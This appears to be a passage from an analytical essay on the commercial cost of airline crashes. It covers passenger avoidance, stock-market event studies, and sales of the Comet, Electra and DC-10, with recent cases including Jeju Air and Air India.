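Savage describes Wong and Yeh's (2003) study of Taiwan as having similar results, but its estimates were much larger. From 1981 to 1999, an airline that had a crash lost about 22% of its monthly traffic, and the effect lasted two and a half months on average. That adds up to about 55% of one month's traffic, roughly four times the American estimate.

Taiwan's other airlines also temporarily lost about 5% of their traffic, so they lost more passengers because of the crash than they gained from any switching. For example, if the airline that crashed had 200,000 monthly passengers and its rivals had 800,000 between them, the airline would lose 44,000 passengers a month and its rivals would lose 40,000.

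Delta and American Airlines both reported a fall in demand in early 2025. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that some people had pulled back on travel after American's fatal crash near Washington and Delta's own non-fatal crash in Toronto (Isidore, 2025, *Fear Of Flying Is Pushing Ticket Sales Down*). American also reported an effect. But both companies had weak sales to explain, and consumer confidence was falling that winter for other reasons.

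Whether a study finds an effect can depend on how it treats minor accidents. Squalli and Saad (2006), in *Accidents airline safety perceptions and consumer demand*, modeled passengers as updating their estimate of an airline's safety over time. In two versions of the analysis, perceived safety had no detectable relationship with the number of people boarding the airline's planes. In a third, which ranked accidents by severity, those with serious injuries or deaths reduced traffic, but those with minor injuries did not. An effect that appears in only one of three versions is not strong evidence, though it is plausible that passengers would respond more to a fatal crash than to one with minor injuries.

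An airline may cut fares to keep passengers after a crash, so passenger numbers alone can understate its losses. Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. In *Post-crash airline pricing*, Zotova (2017) compared the change in Alaska's domestic fares with the change in its competitors' fares (a difference-in-differences analysis). Alaska's fares fell relative to its competitors' only in the months right after the crash. This is a single case, but it suggests that Alaska did not need to keep discounting to retain its passengers.

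### Jeju Air after December 2024

Jeju Air was South Korea's largest low-cost airline when one of its planes crashed at Muan on December 29, 2024, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. By 1 p.m. the next day, customers had canceled about 68,000 tickets, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Too Scared to Fly" Mass Cancellations... Jeju Air Reclaims No.1 Spot*.

Asia Business Daily's *Jeju Air Passengers Plunge 37% Following Muan Airport Disaster Impact* reported that Jeju Air carried 37% fewer passengers on January 2 than on the day of the crash. The crash was on a Sunday and January 2 was a Thursday, so some decline was normal, but traffic at several major rivals fell by only 5% to 10%. The difference suggests that many people were avoiding Jeju Air, though the airline had also made canceling easy by offering free refunds on all tickets booked before the crash.

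Jeju Air then cut 1,878 flights through late March and reduced its fares. In January it fell to third place among low-cost airlines, but in February it was first again with 879,000 passengers. An industry insider took this as a sign that customers' safety concerns had largely eased, but the February figure was still about a fifth below the airline's 2024 average of 1.1 million passengers a month.

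The discounts show up clearly in the airline's revenue. In the second quarter of 2025, its revenue was 26.3% lower than a year earlier, according to Aviation News Online, while it carried 10.6% fewer passengers on 10.1% fewer flights. It therefore earned about 18% less per passenger, although the passenger and flight numbers alone could suggest that people were no longer avoiding it. Over the whole of 2025, revenue fell by 18.4% and passengers by 8.3%, as reported in Bizhankook's *Jeju Air Returns to Profit in Q4*, so revenue per passenger fell by about 11%. Not all of that was due to the crash, because low-cost airlines were also competing harder on fares.

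Passengers did return. The airline carried 19.8% more people from January to May 2026 than in the same months of 2025 (Herald Business, *Cumulative passengers from January to May up 19.8% year on year*). By the end of September it had carried 10.1 million that year (이데일리, 2026, *제주항공, 올해 탑승객 1000만명 돌파…평균 탑승률 91%*), slightly more than three-quarters of its 2024 total, which would be 10.0 million. It also no longer seemed to need deep discounts. In the third quarter it made an operating profit of 54.9 billion won (김, 2026, *제주항공, 3분기 영업익 549억원…흑자전환 성공*), which 홍 (2026), in *제주항공, 깜짝 흑자에 결손금까지 털었다···증권가 기대감↑*, attributes to higher international fares and fuller planes.

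Jeju Air took longer to recover than the few months found in the older studies, but part of the delay came from its own decision to fly less. The figures don't show how quickly passengers would have returned to a full schedule at normal fares.

### Air India after June 2025

An Air India flight to London crashed in Ahmedabad on June 12, 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 people on the ground. Eight days later, the president of an Indian tour operators' association estimated that the airline's bookings had fallen by about 20% and its average fares by 8% to 15%, according to ThePrint's *Air India bookings down 20 pc; fares dip up to 15 pc* (2025). His more detailed estimate, quoted in The Bangladesh Monitor's *Air India fares fall as bookings decline* (2025), was that international bookings had fallen by 18% to 22% and domestic ones by 10% to 12%. These estimates came from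 a trade group, and Air India did not comment on them. However, Rajvanshi (2025), in *Air India slashes international fares after crash*, also found that the airline had cut fares steeply compared with its rivals on routes that used the Boeing 787, the type that had crashed.

The official domestic figures show a much smaller effect:

| Month | Air India group's share of domestic passengers | Events |
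|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 26.5% | Last full month before the crash |
| June 2025 | 27.1% | Crash on June 12 |
| July 2025 | 26.2% | Air India reduces its schedule |
| December 2025 | 29.6% | Rival IndiGo cancels many flights |
| October 2026 | 24.5% | Air India has made further cuts |

The group gained market share in June, the month of the crash. Sharma (2025) reports in *Not everything was gloomy for Indian airlines in June* that it also sold more seats at higher fares on major domestic routes than in May. But the first 11 days of June were before the crash, and many people who flew later that month had probably already bought their tickets.

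July is a better test. The group filled 78.6% of its seats, down 2.9 percentage points from 81.5% in June. The figures published by the aviation blog Network Thoughts (2025) show drops of 1.0 to 1.3 points at IndiGo, Akasa and SpiceJet. July is usually a weak month, so the crash may account for only the 1.6 to 1.9 points by which the group's drop exceeded theirs. Air India was also flying less, which explains some of its lost market share but should have made its remaining flights fuller.

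IndiGo canceled large numbers of flights in December, which left passengers little choice but to switch airlines. Far more passengers switched than after the crash, and IndiGo's market share fell from 63.6% to 59.6% in one month, according to Outlook Business' *Domestic Air Traffic Rises To 16.69 Crore In 2025*.

The Air India group's later decline also followed cuts to its schedule. In October 2026 its main airline carried 17.4% fewer domestic passengers than a year earlier, but it had cut departures by 16.3%, so it carried only about 1% fewer people per flight. In *Akasa Air flies its best month ever while India's domestic market shrinks*, Joshi (2026) thinks the group was deliberately moving domestic flying to its low-cost airline. Indian airlines had also lost Middle Eastern traffic that spring because of the political situation there, according to Business Today's *IndiGo soars to highest-ever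 market share as Air India cuts capacity*.

Domestic figures may understate how many passengers the airline lost. The flight that crashed was international, and the tour operators' estimates suggest that international bookings fell about twice as much as domestic ones.

### ValuJet and Malaysia Airlines

ValuJet and Malaysia Airlines were hurt much more badly, though not only because passengers avoided them. ValuJet was an American discount airline that had grown quickly since 1993. On May 11, 1996, one of its planes caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The airline soon cut its schedule by about half while the FAA inspected it. In June the FAA grounded the airline, so passengers could not fly with it for 15 weeks. It resumed service at the end of September with a much smaller schedule.

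ValuJet had made a profit of about $68 million in 1995, but it had a record of safety problems, and the FAA was already watching it closely. In 1997 it merged with a smaller airline, AirTran, and took its name, probably because ValuJet's managers thought the old name would keep passengers away.

In a poll from the month of the ValuJet crash, 57% of respondents had some or a lot of reservations about discount airlines' safety standards, compared with 38% for commercial airlines, according to the *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*. The poll did not ask about ValuJet by name, and without an earlier poll for comparison, we can't tell how much of the distrust came from the crash.

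Malaysia Airlines was already in serious financial trouble when Flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people on board. It had lost more than 4 billion ringgit in the previous three years. That July, a missile shot down Flight MH17 over Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The airline said its average weekly bookings fell by about a third after the second disaster. Its main shareholder, the Malaysian government's investment fund, took full ownership and cut about 6,000 jobs.

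The fall in bookings is good evidence that travelers avoided Malaysia Airlines, but a financially healthier airline might have survived the loss of business without a rescue. The reaction to MH17 is also striking because a missile attack is weak evidence about an airline's pilots or maintenance, though some people may have blamed the airline for flying over a war zone. After two disasters in just over four months, many travelers may have avoided the airline without considering the causes.

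### Why most passengers come back

A single crash is weak evidence that an airline is dangerous. Suppose a traveler thinks an airline's fatal crash rate is equally likely to be one in 10 million flights or one in 5 million, and the airline then has a fatal crash within half a million flights. A crash that soon is almost twice as likely at the higher rate, so the traveler should raise the probability of that rate from 50% to about 66%. But the estimated risk rises only from one crash in 6.7 million flights to one in 6.0 million, which hardly justifies accepting a longer layover to avoid the airline.

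The same crash would raise a traveler's estimate of the risk more if the traveler already suspected that the airline was much worse than others. If the dangerous kind of airline crashed once every million flights, the estimate would rise by about 60%. This fits Savage's view that passengers can recognize a notoriously bad airline but can't rank the ordinary ones. It could also help explain why ValuJet suffered more than Alaska Airlines.

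The cause of a crash is often unclear while passengers are deciding whether to fly with the airline again. Savage notes that many crashes result from circumstances so strange that passengers can't tell whether to blame the airline, the weather or bad luck. American investigators took nearly three years to blame Alaska Airlines' maintenance for the crash of Flight 261, long after the airline's fares had recovered.

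Some passengers may never have chosen airlines by their safety records. In one survey, only about 30% of fliers ranked these records among their top five reasons for choosing an airline. Others may prefer not to think about the danger. Savage describes an "it will not happen to me" attitude, in which people accept a small risk later for a lower price now. Media coverage also fades, and travelers who were frightened in the week after a crash may be less afraid when they book their next vacation.

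Avoiding an airline can also be difficult. In July 2025 IndiGo and the Air India group together carried 91% of India's domestic passengers, so for most people who wanted to avoid Air India, IndiGo was the only realistic alternative, if it flew at a convenient time. South Korea had several low-cost airlines of similar size, which may be one reason the early reaction against Jeju Air was so sharp.

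Because passengers usually return after a crash, a careless airline may lose less business than its safety record warrants. Savage points out that an airline has to pay for training and maintenance now, while neglecting them may not cause a crash for years. An airline close to bankruptcy has even less reason to spend the money, because it may no longer exist by the time a crash would drive passengers away.

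## What a crash costs an airline on the stock market

Investors estimate an airline's losses within hours of a crash, though passengers may take months to return. In most event studies of American airlines, the airline's shares fall by an average of 1% to 3% in the first few days. That fall reflects everything investors expect the crash to cost, and perhaps some panic, so the penalty for being unsafe is probably smaller than the total fall.

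### How far the shares fall, and whether fault matters

Chance and Ferris (1987) found an average abnormal return of −1.2% on the day of a crash and no significant abnormal return afterwards, according to Havelaar's student thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam. They did not separate crashes by cause, so their average includes both careless and unlucky airlines.

Mitchell and Maloney (1989) divided 56 fatal crashes between 1964 and 1987 into 34 caused by pilot error and 22 for which the airline was not to blame. Rose (1991) describes the study in *Fear of Flying?*, a review of research on airline safety. After the pilot-error crashes, the airline's shares fell by 1.6% in one day and 2.3% in two, a loss of $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars. After the other crashes, shares fell by about half as much, but that estimate was very imprecise.

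Mitchell and Maloney concluded that the market does not penalize airlines for crashes that are not their fault. Rose points out that the results are also consistent with investors treating these crashes the same as those that are the airline's fault. The average one-day losses in the two groups, of 34 and 22 crashes, differed by about 0.8 percentage points. If daily abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 2%, as in MacKinlay's example, the difference would have to be about 1.1 points to be statistically significant.

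Investors also rarely know the cause of a crash on the first day. The official finding may come years later, when its effect on the share price is much harder to detect. Engine makers seem to suffer from this early uncertainty too. *The Influence of Aviation Disasters on Engine Manufacturers* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, 2021) found that engine makers' shares fell by an average of 1.64% in one day, whether or not the engine had caused the crash. That is a surprisingly large loss for companies such as General Electric, which made many other products, so some of it may be unrelated to engine sales.

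Two other estimates of the airline's loss are larger. Walker and colleagues (2005) studied 138 disasters and found an average fall of 2.8% within one trading day. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) is mainly about rival airlines, but Havelaar reports that it also found a loss of 2.7% over three days for the airline whose plane crashed.

| Study | Crashes | Window | Average change in share price |
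|---|---|---|---|
| Chance and Ferris | 46, from 1962 to 1985 | Day of the crash | −1.2% |
| Mitchell and Maloney, pilot error | 34, from 1964 to 1987 | One day; two days | −1.6%; −2.3% |
| Mitchell and Maloney, airline not at fault | 22, from 1964 to 1987 | One day; two days | About half as large |
| Bosch and colleagues | Commercial air crashes | Three days | −2.7% |
| Walker and colleagues | 138, from 1962 to 2003 | One day | −2.8% |

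These studies cover many of the same crashes, so they don't confirm one another as strongly as the table suggests. The period Walker and colleagues studied also includes September 11, 2001. Shares in American and United each fell by about 40% when trading resumed, and if the sample counted the four hijacked flights separately, they would account for about one percentage point of the average fall.

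### More deaths, larger losses

Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013) found in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* that an airline's shares fall further when more people die in a crash. The same maintenance error could kill ten people on a small plane or 200 on a large one, so the death toll is a poor measure of how careless the airline was. The larger fall therefore doesn't show that investors are judging the airline's safety standards, though it can still encourage safety by making the deadliest accidents the most expensive.

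*The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters*, by Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, uses a much larger sample of 610 incidents between 1995 and 2019, in which 12,692 people died. The airlines' share prices became more volatile in the ten days after a crash, especially when many people had died, and the volatility usually subsided within 60 days. Volatility includes rises as well as falls, so this is evidence of uncertainty but not necessarily of a loss.

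They also found that African, European and North American airlines did 6% to 10% worse than the wider market after a crash. Over months, fuel prices and the economy can easily cause a gap of that size. The same airlines had beaten the market by more than 10% before the crash, so some of the decline may only have been the end of a good run.

The newest evidence that crashes hurt airline share prices is weaker still. *Turbulence Ahead?* (Businskyte, 2025), a student paper from Lund University, examined accidents worldwide from 2015 to 2025 and found no significant abnormal returns on the day of the accident or immediately afterwards, even for fatal accidents. Investors may have become calmer about crashes, or the effect may have been too small to detect among ordinary price movements.

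These studies can include only airlines with publicly traded shares. Akyildirim and colleagues note that their data contain few airlines from several countries with many crashes, including India, Nepal and Colombia. The results therefore provide little evidence about state-owned airlines or small private ones.

### Telling switching from spillover

Rival airlines gain when passengers switch to them but lose from spillover, so the two effects may cancel out. That could be why Chance and Ferris found no effect on the rest of the industry.

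Bosch and colleagues separated the effects by measuring how far each rival's markets overlapped with those of the airline that crashed. An airline that flies the same routes can pick up its passengers, while one on the other side of the country can't. But both can suffer if the crash makes people afraid to fly. They therefore fitted a line to the rivals' returns:

rival's abnormal return = a + b × market overlap

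If b is positive, rivals with more overlap do better than those with less, which is a sign of switching. If a is negative, even a rival with no overlap loses value, which is a sign of spillover.

For example, let a be −0.5% and b be 2%, with overlap running from 0 to 1. A rival with no overlap would lose 0.5%, one with an overlap of 0.25 would break even, and one with 0.5 would gain 0.5%. If overlap averaged 0.25, the average change across rivals would be zero, even though some had gained and others had lost.

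Bosch and colleagues found evidence that after a crash some passengers switch to other airlines and some avoid flying. The evidence for switching is more convincing, because it is hard to think of another reason why the shares of an airline's closest competitors would do better than those of other airlines. A fall in every airline's share price could come from fear of flying, but investors may also expect stricter regulation or higher insurance premiums for the whole industry.

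The balance between the two effects seems to depend on the size of the disaster. Ho and colleagues found that rivals' shares rise after crashes with few deaths but fall after large disasters. Borenstein and Zimmerman found no effect on rivals' shares after the eight deadliest crashes in their later data, but eight crashes are too few to settle the question. If Ho and colleagues are right, even a careful airline loses market value when a competitor has a large disaster.

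### When the whole market falls

Some of the first-day reaction may have little to do with airlines. *Sentiment and stock prices* (Kaplanski and Levy, 2010) found that the whole stock market lost an average of more than $60 billion after an aviation disaster, while the actual economic loss was estimated at no more than $1 billion. Prices began to recover within two days. The sample covered large disasters from 1950 to 2007, according to Alpha Architect's *Sentiment and Stock Prices* (2011).

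Kaplanski and Levy attribute the fall to investors' anxiety and bad mood. Option prices, which depend partly on how much investors expect shares to move, implied that the market would become more volatile, but it did not.

The $60 billion average is probably a poor guide to a typical crash. The effect becomes much weaker after allowing for a few extreme events, most of which were acts of terrorism or coincided with unrelated economic news. Demir (2015) found no effect on the Istanbul stock market from five serious accidents involving Turkish airlines, though five accidents may well be too few to detect an effect.

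An event study removes most of this kind of panic when it subtracts the market's movements. But Kaplanski and Levy found that the panic hit riskier companies and less stable industries harder, and many airlines fit that description. If frightened investors pushed the market down by 1% and an airline with a β of 1 down by 1.5%, the event study would report an abnormal return of −0.5%, even if nobody expected the airline to lose customers.

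A first-day fall in the share price is therefore not a reliable measure of a commercial penalty. A loss that lasts is better evidence, and airlines' losses show some sign of lasting for a few days. In the pilot-error crashes that Mitchell and Maloney studied, the loss grew on the second day, when a panic should have been fading.

The evidence for longer periods is poor. In another student thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, Matselyukh found that airlines recovered almost all their losses over the next 60 trading days. But if an airline's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%, their total over 60 days has a standard deviation of about 15%. Even an average over 50 crashes would have a standard error of about 2.2%, as large as the loss, so it would be hard to distinguish a full recovery from none.

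### What the loss consists of

Insurance covers most of the cost of the aircraft and of liability to victims, so most of the fall in share price must come from costs that investors expect the airline to face later.

Higher insurance premiums explain part of an airline's loss in market value after an at-fault crash. Mitchell and Maloney estimated that the extra liability premiums over the next five years added up to about 90% of one year's premium before the crash. Together with the higher cost of insuring the aircraft, this was worth about $10 million in 1990 dollars, or a third to a half of the loss. The estimate for aircraft insurance varied considerably with the statistical model.

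Avoiding higher insurance premiums is one way safety pays, but those premiums don't depend on whether passengers care about safety. Subtracting them leaves a loss of $12 million to $21 million, or roughly 0.9% to 1.6% of the airline's value. That loss includes lost customers, the cost of new inspections and other regulation, any uninsured losses and any panic among investors. Nobody seems to have measured these parts separately for airlines.

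Traffic figures don't settle how much of the remainder comes from lost customers. Rose calculates that Borenstein and Zimmerman's estimates for the period after deregulation imply an average revenue loss of more than $100 million per crash, over three times the largest fall in value that Mitchell and Maloney found. An airline saves little when its planes fly with more empty seats, so most of that lost revenue should have been lost profit. Either investors badly underestimated the damage or, more likely, the traffic estimates were too high. Those estimates came from only 13 crashes and were very uncertain.

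Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, tried to separate the causes of stock market losses for aircraft manufacturers rather than airlines. Manufacturers lost an average of $21.3 million after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and Chalk concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not explain all of it. Rose warns that a single DC-10 crash in 1979 may have strongly affected this average. In addition, the customers a manufacturer might lose are airlines, which know far more about aircraft than passengers do.

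### Whether the loss gives airlines a reason to be safer

In *Market forces and airline safety* (1991), Scheraga and Ornstein argued that even large falls in share price do not directly motivate airlines to improve safety. In their view, prices move after accidents because investors use airline shares for short-term trading. If so, managers could wait for the price to recover without changing how the airline maintains aircraft or trains pilots. Scheraga and Ornstein concluded that the government still had to play a role in airline safety after deregulation.

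Their explanation doesn't account for insurance. An airline pays higher premiums after a crash whatever traders do with its shares, so at least part of the penalty Mitchell and Maloney found gives managers a direct financial reason to prevent crashes.

The stock market loss may still give an airline only a weak reason to improve safety. Suppose an airline has one fatal crash every 5 million flights, and each crash permanently lowers its market value by $31 million. Halving its crash rate would save it an average of $3.10 per flight, or about three cents per passenger on a plane carrying 100 people. Many safety improvements would cost more than that.

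A penalty may even make an airline less safe by leaving it with less money. In earlier research on 35 American airlines, Rose found that an increase of five percentage points in operating profit margin was associated with a fatal accident rate more than 15% lower the next year. The link seemed strongest for small and medium-sized airlines.

The best reply to Scheraga and Ornstein is that an airline may lose much less from an ordinary crash than from becoming unsafe. Rose notes that passengers who forgive one crash might still abandon an airline that let its standards collapse. Fear of this could keep airlines careful, in which case researchers would rarely observe the larger loss.

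But losses would also be small if passengers could not judge safety or did not act on what they knew, and Rose concedes that the studies can't distinguish between these explanations. ValuJet, which had a record of safety problems, lost far more than the usual few percent, and this offers some support for the reply. Yet the FAA grounded the airline within weeks of its crash, so even in that case the most important threat may have come from the regulator.

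## What happened to the Comet, the Electra and the DC-10

Aircraft makers sell to airlines, not to passengers, so a crash can affect their sales differently. The de Havilland Comet, the Lockheed Electra and the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 all sold poorly after fatal crashes exposed faults in them. But all three also had to compete with newer or more economical rivals, so their poor sales don't prove that airlines were rejecting them as unsafe.

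### Why airlines are slow to switch aircraft

Airlines know far more about aircraft than passengers do, so they can judge from an accident report whether a repair will work. They should therefore be less likely than passengers to panic over a fault the maker has fixed, or to overlook one it hasn't.

Airlines also can't change suppliers quickly. They order aircraft years ahead, and each type needs its own trained pilots, mechanics and spare parts. If an airline has 30 aircraft of one type and ten pilots for each, replacing the fleet means retraining 300 pilots. The few rival makers may also have no aircraft to deliver for several years. An airline that loses confidence in a type will therefore often keep flying it but order no more. The maker's deliveries can stay steady for a year or two after a crash while its backlog of undelivered orders shrinks.

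Even an airline that trusts a type of aircraft has to consider the risk that a regulator will ground it. The airline would then still have to pay for planes that were earning nothing.

### The Comet lost its head start

The Comet, the world's first jet airliner, entered service with the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) in May 1952. A year later one broke up in a violent squall near Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board. In January 1954 another broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35. BOAC stopped flying its Comets, modified them and resumed service in March. Two weeks later a Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

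Government engineers put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as happens on every flight. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Repeated pressurization had weakened the metal until a crack spread from the corner of an opening.

De Havilland had to design a stronger aircraft. The Comet 4 began carrying passengers across the Atlantic on October 4, 1958, four and a half years after the grounding. By then airlines had canceled all their outstanding orders for the Comet 2, and Pan Am had dropped an order for three Comet 3s. Boeing's 707, which could carry about twice as many passengers, entered transatlantic service 22 days after the Comet 4. De Havilland sold 76 aircraft of the Comet 4 family, while Boeing built more than 800 707s and Douglas built 556 of its similar DC-8.

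Some airlines did trust the redesigned Comet. BOAC ordered 19 in March 1955, less than a year after the grounding, though as a state-owned airline it had political reasons to buy British. Aerolíneas Argentinas provides better evidence of trust. It ordered six Comet 4s in 1958, lost three in accidents and bought another Comet in 1962.

The 707 would have arrived even if the Comet had not crashed. Boeing had already spent $16 million on a prototype, without a committed customer, and first flew it three months after the grounding. Another British airliner, the Bristol Britannia, had no comparable series of disasters in service, but only 85 were built. It was a turboprop, which uses jet engines to turn propellers, and engine icing delayed it until 1957, when the big jets were close behind.

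The Comet's structural failure probably hurt de Havilland more through lost time than through lasting distrust. Without it, the company could have spent those four and a half years selling and enlarging the only jet airliner in service on Western routes. The 707 would probably have taken most of the long-distance market eventually, but de Havilland would have sold many more aircraft first. Of the three safety failures, the Comet's most clearly changed the outcome.

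### The Electra was repaired just as jets took over

Lockheed's Electra was a turboprop that flew about 100 mph faster than any piston-engined airliner. Lockheed spent more than $50 million developing it, according to the World Airline Historical Society's *The Electra Enigma*, and it entered service in January 1959. An American Airlines Electra crashed in New York within weeks, but investigators blamed the pilots for misreading a new type of altimeter, and the aircraft remained popular.

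That September an Electra lost a wing over Texas, killing 34 people, and in March 1960 another lost a wing over Indiana, killing 63. The FAA's *Lockheed L-188 Electra* explains the cause. A hard landing could break an engine mount in a way that a routine inspection would miss. The loose engine and its propeller could then start to wobble, and if they did so at the wing's natural frequency, the wing shook until it broke off.

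The FAA limited the Electra's speed instead of grounding it. Within days of the second crash, it cut the maximum cruising speed from 324 knots to 225 (259 mph), which eliminated the aircraft's advantage over piston-engined airliners. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which investigated the crashes, wanted a full grounding. Donald Nyrop, the head of Northwest Airlines, wanted to ground at least his own fleet. He told a closed meeting that he had asked Lockheed to return the old Boeing aircraft Northwest had traded in for its Electras. The other airlines persuaded him to keep flying because they feared that if he grounded his Electras, public opinion would force them to ground theirs.

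In the ten days after the second crash, frightened customers canceled nearly 2,300 Electra bookings with American, and every customer who canceled mentioned an earlier Electra crash. If 30 of American's Electras each made four flights a day with 50 passengers, they would have carried 60,000 people in that time, and the cancellations would have equaled about 4% of that number. This estimate leaves out people who chose a different aircraft from the start.

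Lockheed spent about $25 million of its own money strengthening the engine mounts and wings. The FAA lifted the speed limit in January 1961. Time reported then that Lockheed expected to finish modifying all 165 Electras in service by the summer. No Electra has crashed from the same cause since.

Airlines ordered no more Electras after the crashes, and some canceled orders, according to Aviation Week's *From The Archives*. Lockheed ended production in 1961 after building 170, fewer than the 250 it had expected to need to sell to break even. The Los Angeles Times' *Dark History Dogs Lockheed Electra Aircraft* says Lockheed never overcame the damage to the aircraft's reputation.

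But demand was slowing before a wing failed. American placed the first order in June 1955, and by December 1957 Lockheed had orders for 129 Electras, more than four a month. It built 170 in all, so it gained only 41 more after that, or about 1.5 a month up to the second wing failure. Later cancellations may make demand in that period look weaker than it was. Even so, at 1.5 a month Lockheed would not have reached 250 until the summer of 1964. Boeing's 727, a jet for shorter routes, entered service that February. Eastern, the first airline to fly the Electra, had ordered the 727 in 1960, before the FAA lifted the speed limit.

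Makers also lost money on airliners that had no such faults. *The Jetmakers*, a history of the industry, notes that General Dynamics lost enormous sums on its 880 and 990 jets. The book lists bad timing and a market too small for all the competing designs among the reasons airliners failed.

Buyers who didn't need a jet kept using the repaired design. The US Navy adopted a version as a patrol aircraft, the P-3 Orion, and Aviation Week reports that more than 730 were built. The Navy didn't have to worry about frightened passengers, and a patrol aircraft needs endurance more than speed. The Brazilian airline Varig flew Electras between Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo until 1992. So airlines probably stopped ordering the Electra mainly because of jets. The wing failures left Lockheed with a large repair bill and may have lost it a few years of modest sales.

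### The DC-10 lost orders in a shrinking market

The DC-10, a wide-body jet with three engines, had a cargo door that ground crews could close without fully latching it. In June 1972 the door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, but the pilots landed safely. The FAA let McDonnell Douglas make changes voluntarily instead of ordering them. In March 1974 the same failure brought down a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people. The FAA then required a redesign but did not ground the aircraft.

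On May 25, 1979, an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 during takeoff in Chicago. The crash killed 271 people on board and two on the ground. The FAA grounded the DC-10 for 37 days. *Report on the 1979 Chicago Crash* (1979), by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, attributed the crash to damage from American's maintenance procedure, but also cited the design's vulnerability to such damage.

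Some airlines reacted at once. According to the aviation news service The Air Current, Alitalia canceled an order for six DC-10s and chose the Boeing 747, and American gave up options to buy three. By late spring 1980, Air New Zealand, Singapore Airlines, Thai Airways and Philippine Airlines all planned to replace large parts of their DC-10 fleets with Boeing and Airbus jets. Turkish Airlines felt it could not justify buying the aircraft while it was so controversial, which suggests the airline was worried about public opinion as well as engineering. Continental sold four DC-10s to Federal Express, which carried cargo and so did not have to reassure passengers.

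Deliveries rose for another year, as the slow pace of aircraft orders would suggest, and then fell sharply:

| Year | DC-10s delivered | Boeing 747s delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 57 | 30 |
| 1977 | 14 | 20 |
| 1979 | 35 | 67 |
| 1980 | 41 | 73 |
| 1981 | 25 | 53 |
| 1982 | 11 | 26 |

The earlier fall in DC-10 deliveries, from 57 to 14, came after the Paris crash, but also after the 1973 oil crisis and a recession. Deliveries of Lockheed's TriStar, a very similar aircraft with a better safety reputation, fell by about as much.

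Between 1980 and 1982, deliveries fell by 73% for the DC-10, 64% for the 747 and about half for the TriStar. If the DC-10 had declined only as much as the 747, McDonnell Douglas would have delivered about 15 in 1982 instead of 11. The true gap was probably wider, because the DC-10 figures for 1981 and 1982 include tankers for the US Air Force. The DC-10 therefore did worse than its rivals, but a weak market explains much of the decline. A later article in The Air Current also blames the economic downturn for the lack of orders, but says the DC-10 never recovered from the 1979 crisis.

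McDonnell Douglas's president, Sanford McDonnell, told shareholders that the company had lost at least some sales because of the Chicago crash and its aftermath. Two more DC-10s crashed later in 1979, in Mexico City and Antarctica. Both crashes kept the aircraft in the news, although investigators attributed them to human error.

Lockheed's experience suggests that the DC-10 would have struggled even with a clean safety record. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas had built nearly the same aircraft for a market that could barely support one. Lockheed announced in December 1981 that it would stop making its version, the TriStar, and built only 250. McDonnell Douglas built 386 DC-10s for airlines. New twin-engine jets from Airbus and Boeing were also cheaper to run on many routes.

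Despite the damage to its name, McDonnell Douglas launched an updated DC-10, the MD-11, in 1986, and airlines bought 200. The evidence of canceled orders is better for the DC-10 than for the Electra, but a crowded market and more economical rivals probably hurt the DC-10's sales more than safety concerns did.

### Whether passengers avoided the DC-10

Airlines had less reason than they may have thought to worry that passengers would avoid the DC-10. *After the Crash* (Barnett and Lofaso, 1983) found no detectable resistance to flying the plane less than a year after the Chicago crash. The study used federal market-share data for 18 routes to estimate how much traffic the crash had moved to other kinds of aircraft, adjusting for other differences that could distort a simple before-and-after comparison.

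Barnett and Lofaso's method could have missed a short reaction. Zhang (2020), in *A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*, says the later market shares came from six to nine months after the crash, when frightened passengers could already have returned. Barnett and Lofaso also had no data on average fares. Zhang says fares on a given route were fixed at the time, but Congress had deregulated the airlines in 1978, so some may have offered discounts to keep their passengers.

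In July 1989 an engine on another DC-10, flown by United Airlines, broke apart and disabled the hydraulic controls. The pilots crash-landed in Sioux City, Iowa, and more than 100 people died. *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC-10 Crash* (Barnett, Menighetti and Prete, 1992) analyzed travel agency bookings in five states. In the first few weeks, more than a third of the travelers who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight chose another type of aircraft. Within two months, DC-10 bookings were within 10% of the expected level. The airlines apparently never cut DC-10 fares relative to those on other aircraft, so discounts don't explain the recovery.

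If avoidance averaged 20% over those eight weeks, DC-10 flights would have lost about 3% of a year's bookings. Passengers who switched to a different aircraft at the same airline cost it little. An airline that plans to keep an aircraft for 20 years has little reason to choose a different model because of a loss that size.

Barnett later wrote in INFORMS's *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (2020) that resistance to the DC-10 had practically disappeared by the end of 1989. That is plausible, but the bookings data stopped about two months after the crash, when some travelers were still avoiding the plane.

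Surveys also found some lasting distrust after Chicago. In the summer of 1980, McDonnell Douglas reported that 10% of the public still had a "deep concern" about the DC-10 and 5% said they would not fly on it. This may not contradict the traffic data, because a study of 18 routes could easily miss a 5% loss. Some of those people may also have flown on a DC-10 without knowing it. American began replacing the "DC-10 Luxury Liner" lettering on its aircraft with "American Airlines Luxury Liner", according to *Memorial Day*, a post on the pilot's blog Ask the Pilot.

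### What investors expected McDonnell Douglas to lose

Judging by its share price, investors at first seem to have expected the Chicago crash to cost McDonnell Douglas much more than a typical crash costs an airline. Rose reports Chalk's 1986 finding that the company lost about 10% of its market value, or roughly $100 million, in the first four days after the crash, which included only one trading day because of a holiday weekend. It lost another 10% when the FAA grounded the DC-10. Those losses were far larger than any direct cost of the crash, so investors may have expected lower sales.

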